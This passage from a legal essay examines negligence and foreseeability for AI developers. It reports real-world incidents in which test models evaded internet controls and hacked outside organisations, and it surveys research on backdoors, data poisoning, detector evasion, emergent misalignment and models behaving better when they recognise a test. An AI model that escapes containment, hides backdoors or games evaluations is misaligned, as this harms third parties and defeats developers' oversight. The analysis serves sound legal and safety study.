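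A broad description also does not settle who should pay when several parties could have foreseen the same thing. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, raises this objection to Lior and discusses a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed on his behalf to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship. Both he and the developer could have foreseen that an agent might exceed its instructions. Yao proposes that courts check the agent's log to find where it exceeded what the user had authorised.

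Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that existing law already takes the broad view. Negligence requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable, and Herbosch considers the categories easy to name because current systems perform specific tasks. For example, a diagnostic tool may misread a scan, and a self-driving car may crash. Herbosch makes this argument mainly about deployers and accepts that it might fail for a future AI with general intelligence, whose behaviour could be so surprising that even the category of harm would be unpredictable.

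That assumption about specific tasks fits a diagnostic tool better than a foundation model, which people may use for medical advice, programming and running a business. A deployer that puts the model to one use can still identify the likely harms fairly easily. The developer has many more harms to consider, but their number does not make them unforeseeable. Herbosch's argument probably still holds for most of them, though a developer will more often be able to claim that it reasonably overlooked one.

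Abungu proposes that, when deciding duty, judges treat as foreseeable any personal injury that an autonomous agent causes through misuse, misalignment or malfunction. Suppose an agent scheduling operations at a hospital wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In a state where courts look closely at the facts when deciding duty, the developer might get the case dismissed by arguing that nobody could have predicted this particular error. Under Abungu's rule, the family would get past that stage, and the jury would decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the death was too remote a consequence.

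Abungu justifies the rule by arguing that developers choose to make their models unpredictable. The argument builds on work by Andrew Selbst and colleagues on abstraction, the engineering practice of specifying a system's inputs and intended outputs while leaving other matters aside. Developers could use simpler methods that people can follow, such as decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of explicit questions. They use large neural networks instead because these perform better. Abungu calls such decisions "abstraction choices" and thinks a developer should not escape liability by saying its model is opaque, since it chose that opacity.

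Justice Kellogg made a similar point about MacPherson's wheel when he refused to let Buick rely on the paint that hid the wood. But Buick could have bought the same wheel unpainted, whereas an AI developer must often choose between an opaque model and no model, because no decision tree can do what a foundation model does. Abungu partly concedes this by saying that abstraction choices are why the technology works as it does. The argument is still a good reason to make developers answer for their models in court, but it does not show that they were careless to build them.

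It is also unclear whether duty is the main obstacle. Abungu thinks juries already treat plaintiffs fairly on proximate cause, but lists "an unexpected chain of events" among the reasons a claim can fail on that element. An AI developer is likely to make that argument. Abungu's rule would get the hospital case to a jury, but the family might then need something like Weil's rule to win.

Another question is whose foresight should count. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary people cannot be expected to predict how AI will behave. They assume that a fluent speaker understands the world roughly as they do, and this assumption is unreliable for AI. Rane describes an image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves very well until researchers discovered that it was recognising snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. Developers know to expect such surprises and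 can investigate them. The paradox is that they currently have little incentive to do so, because what they find could be used against them.

Negligence law already partly addresses this, because it holds developers responsible for what they should have known. Rane would go further by having courts presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do. A developer could rebut the presumption by, for example, publishing a full analysis of the model's behaviour or having independent testers examine it across its real uses, which would give developers an incentive to investigate their models. However, a court would still need evidence that the developer could have foreseen an injury, not just surprising behaviour.

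Courts may not settle on any of these approaches. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) considers it unclear how judges will decide whether an AI injury was unforeseeable. It calls foreseeability "a somewhat nebulous and pliable concept" and points out that judges sometimes use the word when they mean that liability would be unfair. Whether a judge describes the harm as "a fire" or "a fire caused by a calendar entry" may therefore depend on who the judge thinks should pay.

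### Does Cardozo's test require more?

Cardozo required the danger to be probable, not just foreseeable. Abungu reads *MacPherson* as extending a duty to anyone whose injury was reasonably foreseeable, a looser standard than Cardozo's. The proposed category of misuse, misalignment and malfunction includes many injuries that are possible but very unlikely.

An agent that controls stoves or schedules heart surgery should pass Cardozo's test anyway. If its developer makes it carelessly, someone will probably get hurt, even if nobody can predict which fault will cause the injury. A chatbot is a harder case, because a single conversation is very unlikely to injure anyone. But if careless training causes it to give dangerous medical advice in one conversation in ten million, and people have 100 million conversations with it every day, it will give dangerous advice about ten times a day. Danger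 to some user is then close to certain, even though the danger to any particular user is remote.

Cardozo did not have to choose between these ways of counting, because a single car with a rotten wheel was dangerous enough. Counting across all users seems more sensible for AI. A bad wheel endangers the people in and around one car, but a fault in a model is present in every copy, and the developer decides once, for all users, how carefully to train and test it.

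In many states today, the plaintiff may not need to satisfy Cardozo's test. Herbosch cites a general duty to take reasonable care whenever one's conduct creates a risk of physical harm to others. The probability of harm then matters mainly in deciding whether the developer breached that duty. If the plaintiff describes the risk only as "some malfunction", it is easy to prove that the developer could foresee it but hard to say what the developer should have done about it.

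### When a user misuses the model

Many of the worst harms from AI would involve a person who meant to cause them. Lior thinks misuse should be fairly easy to prove, but she defines it as a model working as its malicious creators planned. That definition doesn't cover a user who abuses a model its developer made in good faith. In that case, the developer will argue that the user's crime was an intervening cause, a later event that breaks the causal chain between the developer's carelessness and the harm.

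According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is that misuse breaks the chain of causation only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. They give the example of a company that releases a powerful model without carefully evaluating how criminals might use it or adding reasonable safeguards. Within months, someone uses the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The company would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable, because AI experts and the companies themselves have warned about serious misuse, and safety statutes now list some of the catastrophic harms they are meant to prevent.

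This rule makes sense because, if developers should install safeguards in case criminals misuse their models, a criminal's misuse should not excuse a developer who installed none. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, takes this view of third-party wrongdoing generally. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which Rane discusses, the California Supreme Court held that therapists may have a duty to protect someone whom their patient threatens to kill. But the patient in that case had told his therapist about his plan, and the intended victim was identifiable. An AI developer usually doesn't know who will misuse its model or whom they will hurt.

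A defendant can escape liability even when the harm was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have protected gun makers from claims over foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be socially undesirable or too hard to administer. States have differed widely on whether gun makers should be liable for mass shootings, and they may differ as much over AI.

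The hardest case is capability-triggered misuse, where a user exploits an ability that pre-release testing did not reveal. For example, a developer might foresee that criminals would try to use its model for hacking, but careful tests might have suggested that the model was not good enough to help them. A court following *Hughes* would probably treat an unexpected hacking technique as a new way for a known danger to arise, so the criminal's act would not break the chain of causation. But the victim would still have to prove a breach of duty, and the careful tests and their reassuring results would be good evidence against one.

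A developer might also argue that the AI itself was the intervening cause. Abungu describes an argument by the legal scholars Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland that an AI's unforeseeable actions often break the link between a human mistake and the harm. California restricted this argument in 2025 with a statute, AB 316. Yao explains that it prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence.

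Under AB 316, the plaintiff still has to prove negligence or some other ground of liability. The developer of the home agent could not defend itself by saying that the agent, rather than the company, had decided to turn on the stove, but it could argue that it took reasonable care or that nobody could have foreseen the fire. The forbidden defence and the foreseeability argument may overlap in practice, since a developer can describe almost any autonomous decision as unforeseeable. Courts that accepted that description too readily would in effect allow the defence that AB 316 forbids.

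### What did the July 2026 incidents make foreseeable?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The companies had run the models without all the safeguards they use for public releases, to measure what the models could do.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how several OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had directed them to do this. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

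Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs, which the company began after OpenAI's disclosure. The company found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, with the earliest incidents dating from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator. One model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the most recent model stopped.

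An accident can be foreseeable even if it is the first of its kind. OpenAI at first called its case an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*), and a defendant might use such words to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. But in 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues had described an imaginary case in which a company tests a model's abilities by having it write a computer worm, and the worm escapes the test environment through a weakness in the company's containment. The details are different, but the general danger of a hacking test escaping into the outside world was already in print.

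OpenAI also had some warning of its own. An internal team had seen agents gain forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI says the significance of the agents' communications with one another was not apparent to the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July. A plaintiff could argue that the company should have connected these facts. OpenAI could reply that its models exploited previously unknown security flaws, and that nobody could have predicted the route they took. Under *Hughes*, that reply would probably not be enough if the company had been careless about containment, which the plaintiff would need to prove separately.

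An argument about the route would help Anthropic less, since its models reached the internet through an open connection. Anthropic acknowledges that several precautions could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every internet connection before the tests and monitoring the runs as they happened. Neither precaution required anyone to predict what the models would do. The company also explains that it tests models before release "precisely because we don't yet know what" they can do, which is a reason to expect surprises during the tests.

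The incidents are less useful to someone injured by a released product, because Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. The reported harm was also to computer systems and data, and Abungu's proposed duty covers only personal injury.

They matter much more for future tests. On 29 July, the evaluator involved in Anthropic's incidents told OpenAI that a faulty test environment had let OpenAI's models onto the internet too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident on 4 August, in which an Anthropic model that had deliberately been given internet access took unauthorised actions. A developer that now runs a hacking test without checking that it is contained is much like the hospital Lord Justice Denning imagined in *Roe*, which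 carried on as before despite the textbook's warning.

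## Can inspection find a backdoor hidden in a model?

The danger of backdoors has been publicly known for years. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a programme on hidden backdoors in February 2019, and Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues describe its results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A developer could hardly argue now that backdoors are unforeseeable, but it could more plausibly argue that no reasonable inspection would have found the one that caused the harm.

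### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A backdoored model responds normally to almost every input a tester might try. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes small language models that usually name a country's capital correctly even when the user suggests the wrong city, but agree with the user if the question begins with a secret phrase. Without the phrase, they are right about 88% of the time, as they would be with no backdoor, so a tester sees no sign that anything is wrong.

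Guessing the phrase is not practical. One of these models has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words), which can form about six billion billion four-token sequences. A tester who tried a million sequences a second would need roughly 185,000 years to try them all.

A developer also can't rely on safety training to remove a backdoor it hasn't found. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and found that the backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites this result as a reason to develop new defences.

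An attacker may not need much access either. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At every size, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

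The backdoor in that experiment only made the model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues also taught an existing model to comply with harmful requests, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. In another experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. The leading models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, and the experiments do not show that 250 documents would be enough to plant a backdoor in them.

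### What "undetectable" means in theory

Some backdoors are provably impossible to detect, under certain assumptions. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it turn any application into one the model will approve, by changing a few small details. The bank can check the model's accuracy on sample applications, but those will not include the altered ones. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one without the key. (An efficient procedure is roughly one whose running time does not explode as the model grows.)

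The strength of the proof depends on what the inspector can see. If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, the firm can hide a backdoor in any model. This requires only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which most of modern cryptography already assumes. The proof does not show that the backdoor would stay hidden from someone who examined the model's weights (its parameters). That person might notice the part of the model that checks for the key, but still could not work out an input that would trigger the backdoor.

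Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that some backdoors stay hidden from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. These proofs cover two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer between input and output. One proof relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and the other on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in random data. Neither proof applies to a modern language model, which has many layers, all adjusted during training.

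More recent work covers deeper networks. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a backdoor can stay hidden even from an inspector with unlimited computing power. The network's first layer must consist of random numbers that training leaves alone, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, the best possible detector has an advantage over guessing of at most about

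√(*m*/*n*)

leaving aside logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses a million numbers into a hundred, this is 1%. An inspector with a model that is equally likely to be honest or backdoored would then judge it correctly about 50.5% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues also discuss an earlier proof that does extend to some language models, but even the honest versions of those models would have to contain specially scrambled circuits. They consider that method far from practical.

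In all these proofs, whoever trains the model plants the backdoor. A developer that does so commits a deliberate wrong, so whether it inspected the model carefully is not at issue. The proofs matter more to a customer who receives the model, or to a developer whose employee has tampered with it.

An outsider who can only slip poisoned examples into the training data has fewer ways to hide a backdoor. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can teach a model which inputs are triggers only through labelled examples. An inspector who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker can learn the same rule by repeating the attacker's training. If the rule is too hard for the inspector to learn, it is also too hard for the model, so the attack fails. Kaneko tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With an easy rule,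 the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs 86% to 94% of the time, and the inspector's models 85% to 93% of the time. With a hard rule, both scored about 50%, the level of chance.

This weakens any defence that cryptography made a poisoned-data backdoor impossible to find, but it does not show that a developer could have found the backdoor before release. Kaneko's result concerns working out the trigger rule, and it assumes that the inspector already has examples of triggers. Investigators may have such examples after an accident even if nobody had them before. In one experiment, a search method could extract usable examples from the model itself when the trigger combined up to eight phrases, but it mostly failed with ten. The method also required knowing what response to look for.

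### What the detectors find

Researchers can inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, as well as its answers. Reese and colleagues report tests of probes, simple classifiers that read these activations to tell triggered inputs from ordinary ones. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing, the probes averaged 0.998 when the attacker's response came immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. The probes had learned from labelled examples of triggered inputs, which an inspector looking for an unknown backdoor would not have.

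Other probes can be trained without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes some that scored above 0.99 on models like Hubinger's after training only on generic pairs of contrasting prompts. These probes still react only when the trigger appears in the input, so they are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting it before release. An attacker who knew about the probe might also train the backdoor to evade it.

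Microsoft's scanner can search for a backdoor before anyone has used the trigger. It relies on the finding in *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious phrases, and ranks them by how strongly they draw the model's attention and how predictable they make its output. The inspector needs the model's weights but does not need to know the trigger or what it does. Microsoft tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of 41 backdoored models, according to Khilar, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. With so few clean models, the result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 20%.

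The scanner works best when a fixed phrase produces a fixed response. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a test on 18 models whose answers attackers had biased across a whole task, with no special phrase needed to trigger the bias. The scanner's automatic score flagged none of them. However, the text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the biased content, so a person reading that text might have noticed a problem.

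Triggers based on meaning are also hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the harmful behaviour when they looked for meaning-based triggers, and they succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

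These rates affect breach and causation differently. A careful developer does not know beforehand what kind of backdoor a model may have, so the value of running the scanner depends on how well it works across all the kinds that are reasonably likely. After an accident, the parties may know which kind it was. If the backdoor used a fixed phrase and response, the scanner's detection of 36 out of 41 such backdoors is strong evidence that it would have caught this one. If the backdoor resembled the 18 that the scanner missed, a plaintiff might prove that the developer should have run the scanner and still lose on causation.

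The IARPA programme had similarly uneven results. One team's detector looks for the attacker's fixed response instead of the trigger. It averaged 0.98 on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, while older methods averaged 0.61. But the programme's main language-model test included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, and an attacker with many chances to use a backdoor may not need it to work every time. When evaluators tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, at least one detector fell from a perfect score to roughly chance. Twelve models are too few to give a dependable rate, and an earlier test on question-answering models found only a small drop.

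False alarms were a persistent problem. Reese and colleagues explain that clean models can learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and detectors may mistake these shortcuts for planted triggers. The expense of investigating each alarm is part of the burden in Hand's formula.

Khilar's scanner, published in November 2026, compares a suspect model's weights with those of the trusted model it was adapted from, without running the suspect model. It uses at least five clean adaptations to establish what ordinary changes look like. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, and an adjusted version raised no false alarms on six clean models. Khilar then trained backdoors specifically to evade the scanner. It found none of them, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The experiments provide little evidence about models with more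 than about a billion parameters.

Expert investigators may do better than an automatic scanner. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective and asked them to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This suggests that a developer, which has the weights and the data, can fairly be expected to find more than an outside tester with access only to the finished service. However, the model had no trigger phrase, so the exercise does not give a success rate for finding backdoors.

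### Three classes of discoverability

Whether a developer was negligent in missing a backdoor depends partly on the effort needed to find it. A routine test would find some backdoors. The best candidate is one with a fixed trigger phrase and response in a fairly small model, because Microsoft has released its scanner and anyone with the weights can run it without retraining the model. A developer that skipped this scan in late 2026 would be in much the same position as Buick, which never inspected the wood. A developer that released its model before the scanner existed has a good defense under *Roe*, unless another suitable test was available. It is much less clear that any routine test works on the largest models. Reese and colleagues say that systems of more than about seven billion parameters still need study and call large language models an unsolved security problem.

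Finding other backdoors would take a costly or expert investigation, in which specialists might search the training data, examine activations and follow up weak signs that a scanner scores as harmless. Reasonable care will not require this work for every model. It is more likely to do so when a model will control something dangerous, or when the developer has a particular reason for suspicion, such as an unexplained change to the training files.

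Some backdoors escape every known test of the finished model. The mathematically hidden ones remain undetectable as long as the proofs' assumptions hold. Researchers cannot yet find the others, but a better scanner might find some of them. In eight models that Khilar trained to evade the scanner, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the weights, although the overall score missed it.

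Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that developers can sometimes remove or weaken a backdoor even when no test can find it, depending on the task the model performs. If a practical method of this kind existed for a particular product, a plaintiff could argue that the developer should have used it, without having to prove that any inspection would have found the backdoor. For most models, though, Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem even after someone has found the backdoor.

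### Checking where the data and weights came from

Besides testing the finished model, a developer can inspect the model's training data and any weights obtained from others, much as a carmaker could test hickory before it went into a wheel.

Provenance checks can sometimes guard against mathematically hidden backdoors too. In the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues designed to escape an inspector who has the model's weights, the cheating firm follows the training procedure faithfully and tampers only with the random numbers. A customer could prevent this by supplying the random numbers itself and requiring proof that the firm trained the model as agreed. Producing that proof would take much more computing than the training alone. The proof would also help little if the customer had hired the firm for its expertise and did not know how the model should be trained.

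The checks can be simpler for weights downloaded from a public site. The company using them can confirm who published them and whether the file matches the publisher's release. Reese and colleagues warn about lookalike names that trick people into downloading the wrong material, and about insiders who can alter data or models directly. Careful access records would help with insiders and would also help investigators after an accident, whichever company the law expects to make the checks.

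Text that developers collect from the open web is the hardest material to check. A company could reasonably review a few thousand examples from a contractor, but not every page in a dataset of hundreds of billions of tokens. Reese and colleagues accept that no single organisation can fully vet such sources. A developer could still record where each document came from, avoid sources with a history of tampering, and search for clusters of strange text. Those checks might miss 250 well-disguised documents. To argue that the developer should have found them, a plaintiff would need evidence of a filter that would have caught them.

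## Can pre-release testing find emergent behaviour and unknown capabilities?

A model can behave dangerously even if nobody has planted a backdoor in it. Developers look for such behaviour mainly by giving the model questions and tasks and having a person or another model grade what it does. One harmful answer proves that the model can produce them, but a safe answer proves much less, because models usually pick their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently next time. A clean test record is therefore evidence about how often the model fails, and its strength depends on how many tests the developer ran and how closely they resembled real use.

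### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of failing each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening, and treat that as the highest rate the record leaves plausible. For large *n*, this upper bound is about

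3/*n*

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the model fails less than three times in 10,000. But if people use the model 50 million times a day, a rate just below that limit would mean almost 15,000 failures a day.

A much rarer failure can still do a lot of harm. A failure that happens once in a million uses has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, yet at 50 million uses a day it will happen about 50 times a day. The developer would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

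The same arithmetic bears on but-for causation. A plaintiff who argues that the developer should have run 500,000 tests would ordinarily lose, because that many tests would have had only a 39% chance of catching a one-in-a-million failure. With a million tests the chance is 63%, which is enough if the developer would have noticed the failure and acted on it. The plaintiff must still show that reasonable care required a million tests. That number is plausible for a large company, since OpenAI researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations for a single study, described below.

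The formula assumes that the tests are independent and that the grader recognises every failure. A developer that asks each of 100 questions 100 times runs 10,000 tests but learns about only 100 questions. If the grader misses half of the failures, the developer needs twice as many tests to reach the same confidence.

Asking each question only once has the opposite weakness, because a model that gets a question wrong one time in ten will probably look reliable on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and tested 18 models. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated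 tries and all the variants.

These figures do not show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five leading models had already got wrong. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But the gap shows that a model can have a high average score and still be unreliable on some questions. All five models reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so each could answer every question, but not every time. A deployer that needs the right answer every time would learn more from the lower score.

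Developers can also estimate the rate of a rare failure without waiting for it to happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test question is to produce a harmful response, even when that probability is tiny. The highest probabilities in a sample rise predictably as the sample grows, so a developer can extrapolate from a small test to a large release. The forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many questions as the developer had tested, for behaviours including help with dangerous chemical synthesis. If this method suits the risk, a developer could not easily defend a small test by saying it could not afford a large one. However, the forecast covers only questions like those in the sample.

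### Why real use differs from the test sample

Testers usually write difficult or provocative questions, which help find failures but are a poor guide to how often customers will encounter them. Customers also use the system in ways that no tester thought of.

OpenAI has tried to make pre-release testing more like real use by replaying past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply. The researchers used an automated audit to look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and graders to count instances of 20 known kinds. After the release, they used the same graders on real conversations to see how well the test had predicted the model's behaviour.

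Across three releases, the predicted rates tracked the real ones closely (a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale) and were generally within a factor of two to five of them. For the kinds of prohibited content whose frequency changed substantially, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult questions. But for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as before.

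The worst prediction concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had looked something up. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They think this was mainly because their test set-up did not match the live product closely enough. 10,000 tests would have had a 97% chance of producing at least one case at the real rate, but only about a 16% chance at the rate in the test set-up. A developer in that position would gain more by making its tests realistic than by running twice as many.

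Replaying old conversations also cannot show what people will do with abilities the old model lacked. Williams and colleagues warn that a simulation of a million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting the estimate for that bias, but this requires some idea of which conversations those are.

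### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an emergent behaviour that few testers would have thought to look for. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity.

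Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and got a stronger effect from bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money fast, it proposed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so someone skimming the training data may miss the cause. Models trained on the corresponding good advice did not become misaligned.

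The effect can be very common once it appears. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports tests of three models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports datasets. On questions outside those subjects, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers were misaligned. At the lowest rate, ten independent answers would have about a 96% chance of including at least one misaligned answer. A developer can find a problem this common with a small test, as long as the test covers subjects other than the one it trained the model on.

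Before 2025, a developer that fine-tuned a model on code could reasonably have tested only the code the model wrote. That is much harder to justify now, because a plaintiff could point to a cheap test, a published reason for running it and a high chance that it would have revealed the defect.

It is less clear how often fine-tuning has this effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and the effect was more severe in larger models. Stopping the training early usually prevented it while keeping over 90% of the improvement on the intended task. Other researchers have produced the effect in models of many families and sizes. Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure the effect. Domingues and colleagues note that most studies use a small set of questions, sometimes fewer than ten, and that the reported rate also depends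 on which model grades the answers and the cutoff for counting an answer as misaligned.

Their own test, EMERGE, uses 3,202 questions about eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They applied it to eight models and 13 training datasets, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could differ greatly in how they misbehaved. A developer that checks only the overall rate might therefore miss a behaviour that later injures someone.

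Predicting a failure before training is harder than finding it afterward. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict if training a given model on a given dataset would make a particular failure, such as deception or flattery, meaningfully more common. It did in about 22% of the test cases. Leading models that read a sample of the data and made a direct prediction did little better than guessing. A more elaborate system, in which one model inspected the data and a statistical formula combined its ratings with other information, was right 69.7% of the time on a set with equal numbers of both outcomes. The study measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not match what a model does in conversation. A developer that relied on such a forecast instead of testing the finished model would be taking a considerable risk.

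A model's internal activity may also reveal the problem early. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature, which they associate with a "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned model they examined. It sometimes signalled misalignment before any appeared in the model's answers. In one experiment, further training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment from the test results.

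A developer should not assume such a repair is complete. Domingues and colleagues cite work showing that some remedies only hide the problem, leaving a model that passes the standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its bad training data. A developer could unintentionally create something like a backdoor this way.

### What if the model recognises the test?

Unlike a wheel, a model may behave differently when it is being inspected, because it can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. Among each company's models, the newest scored highest.

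Williams and colleagues found an even sharper difference in a narrower comparison. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from several standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations looked much more like real ones to the model.

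The ability to recognise a test matters legally only if the model acts differently as a result, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Knecht and colleagues on open models that write out their reasoning. Adding or removing statements that the models were being tested had little effect on their answers. Other studies it cites found that changing a model's awareness of the test changed its behaviour, in different directions for different models. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

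In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without the line and 53% with it. Anyone who tested Fable 5.2 only with that line would have seen about a fifth as much cheating as there was without it. The experiment used one artificial task and one added line, which peralice picked as the most "telling" change from an earlier post. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

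Anthropic has looked for the same effect using tools that read a model's internal states during safety tests. Another model then judges whether awareness of the test influenced the tested model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company found a link between this awareness and a concrete choice in 43% of test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for not reporting how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Without that information, nobody can use the 43% figure to correct the test results.

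If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the 3/*n* bound describes only its behaviour under test, and the rate in real use could be much higher. Running more tests of the same kind then makes the developer more confident in a misleading figure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

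Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This disclosure is useful to the public, but a plaintiff could quote it to show that Anthropic, unlike the anaesthetist in *Roe*, knew its tests might give misleading results.

### Abilities that the testers did not bring out

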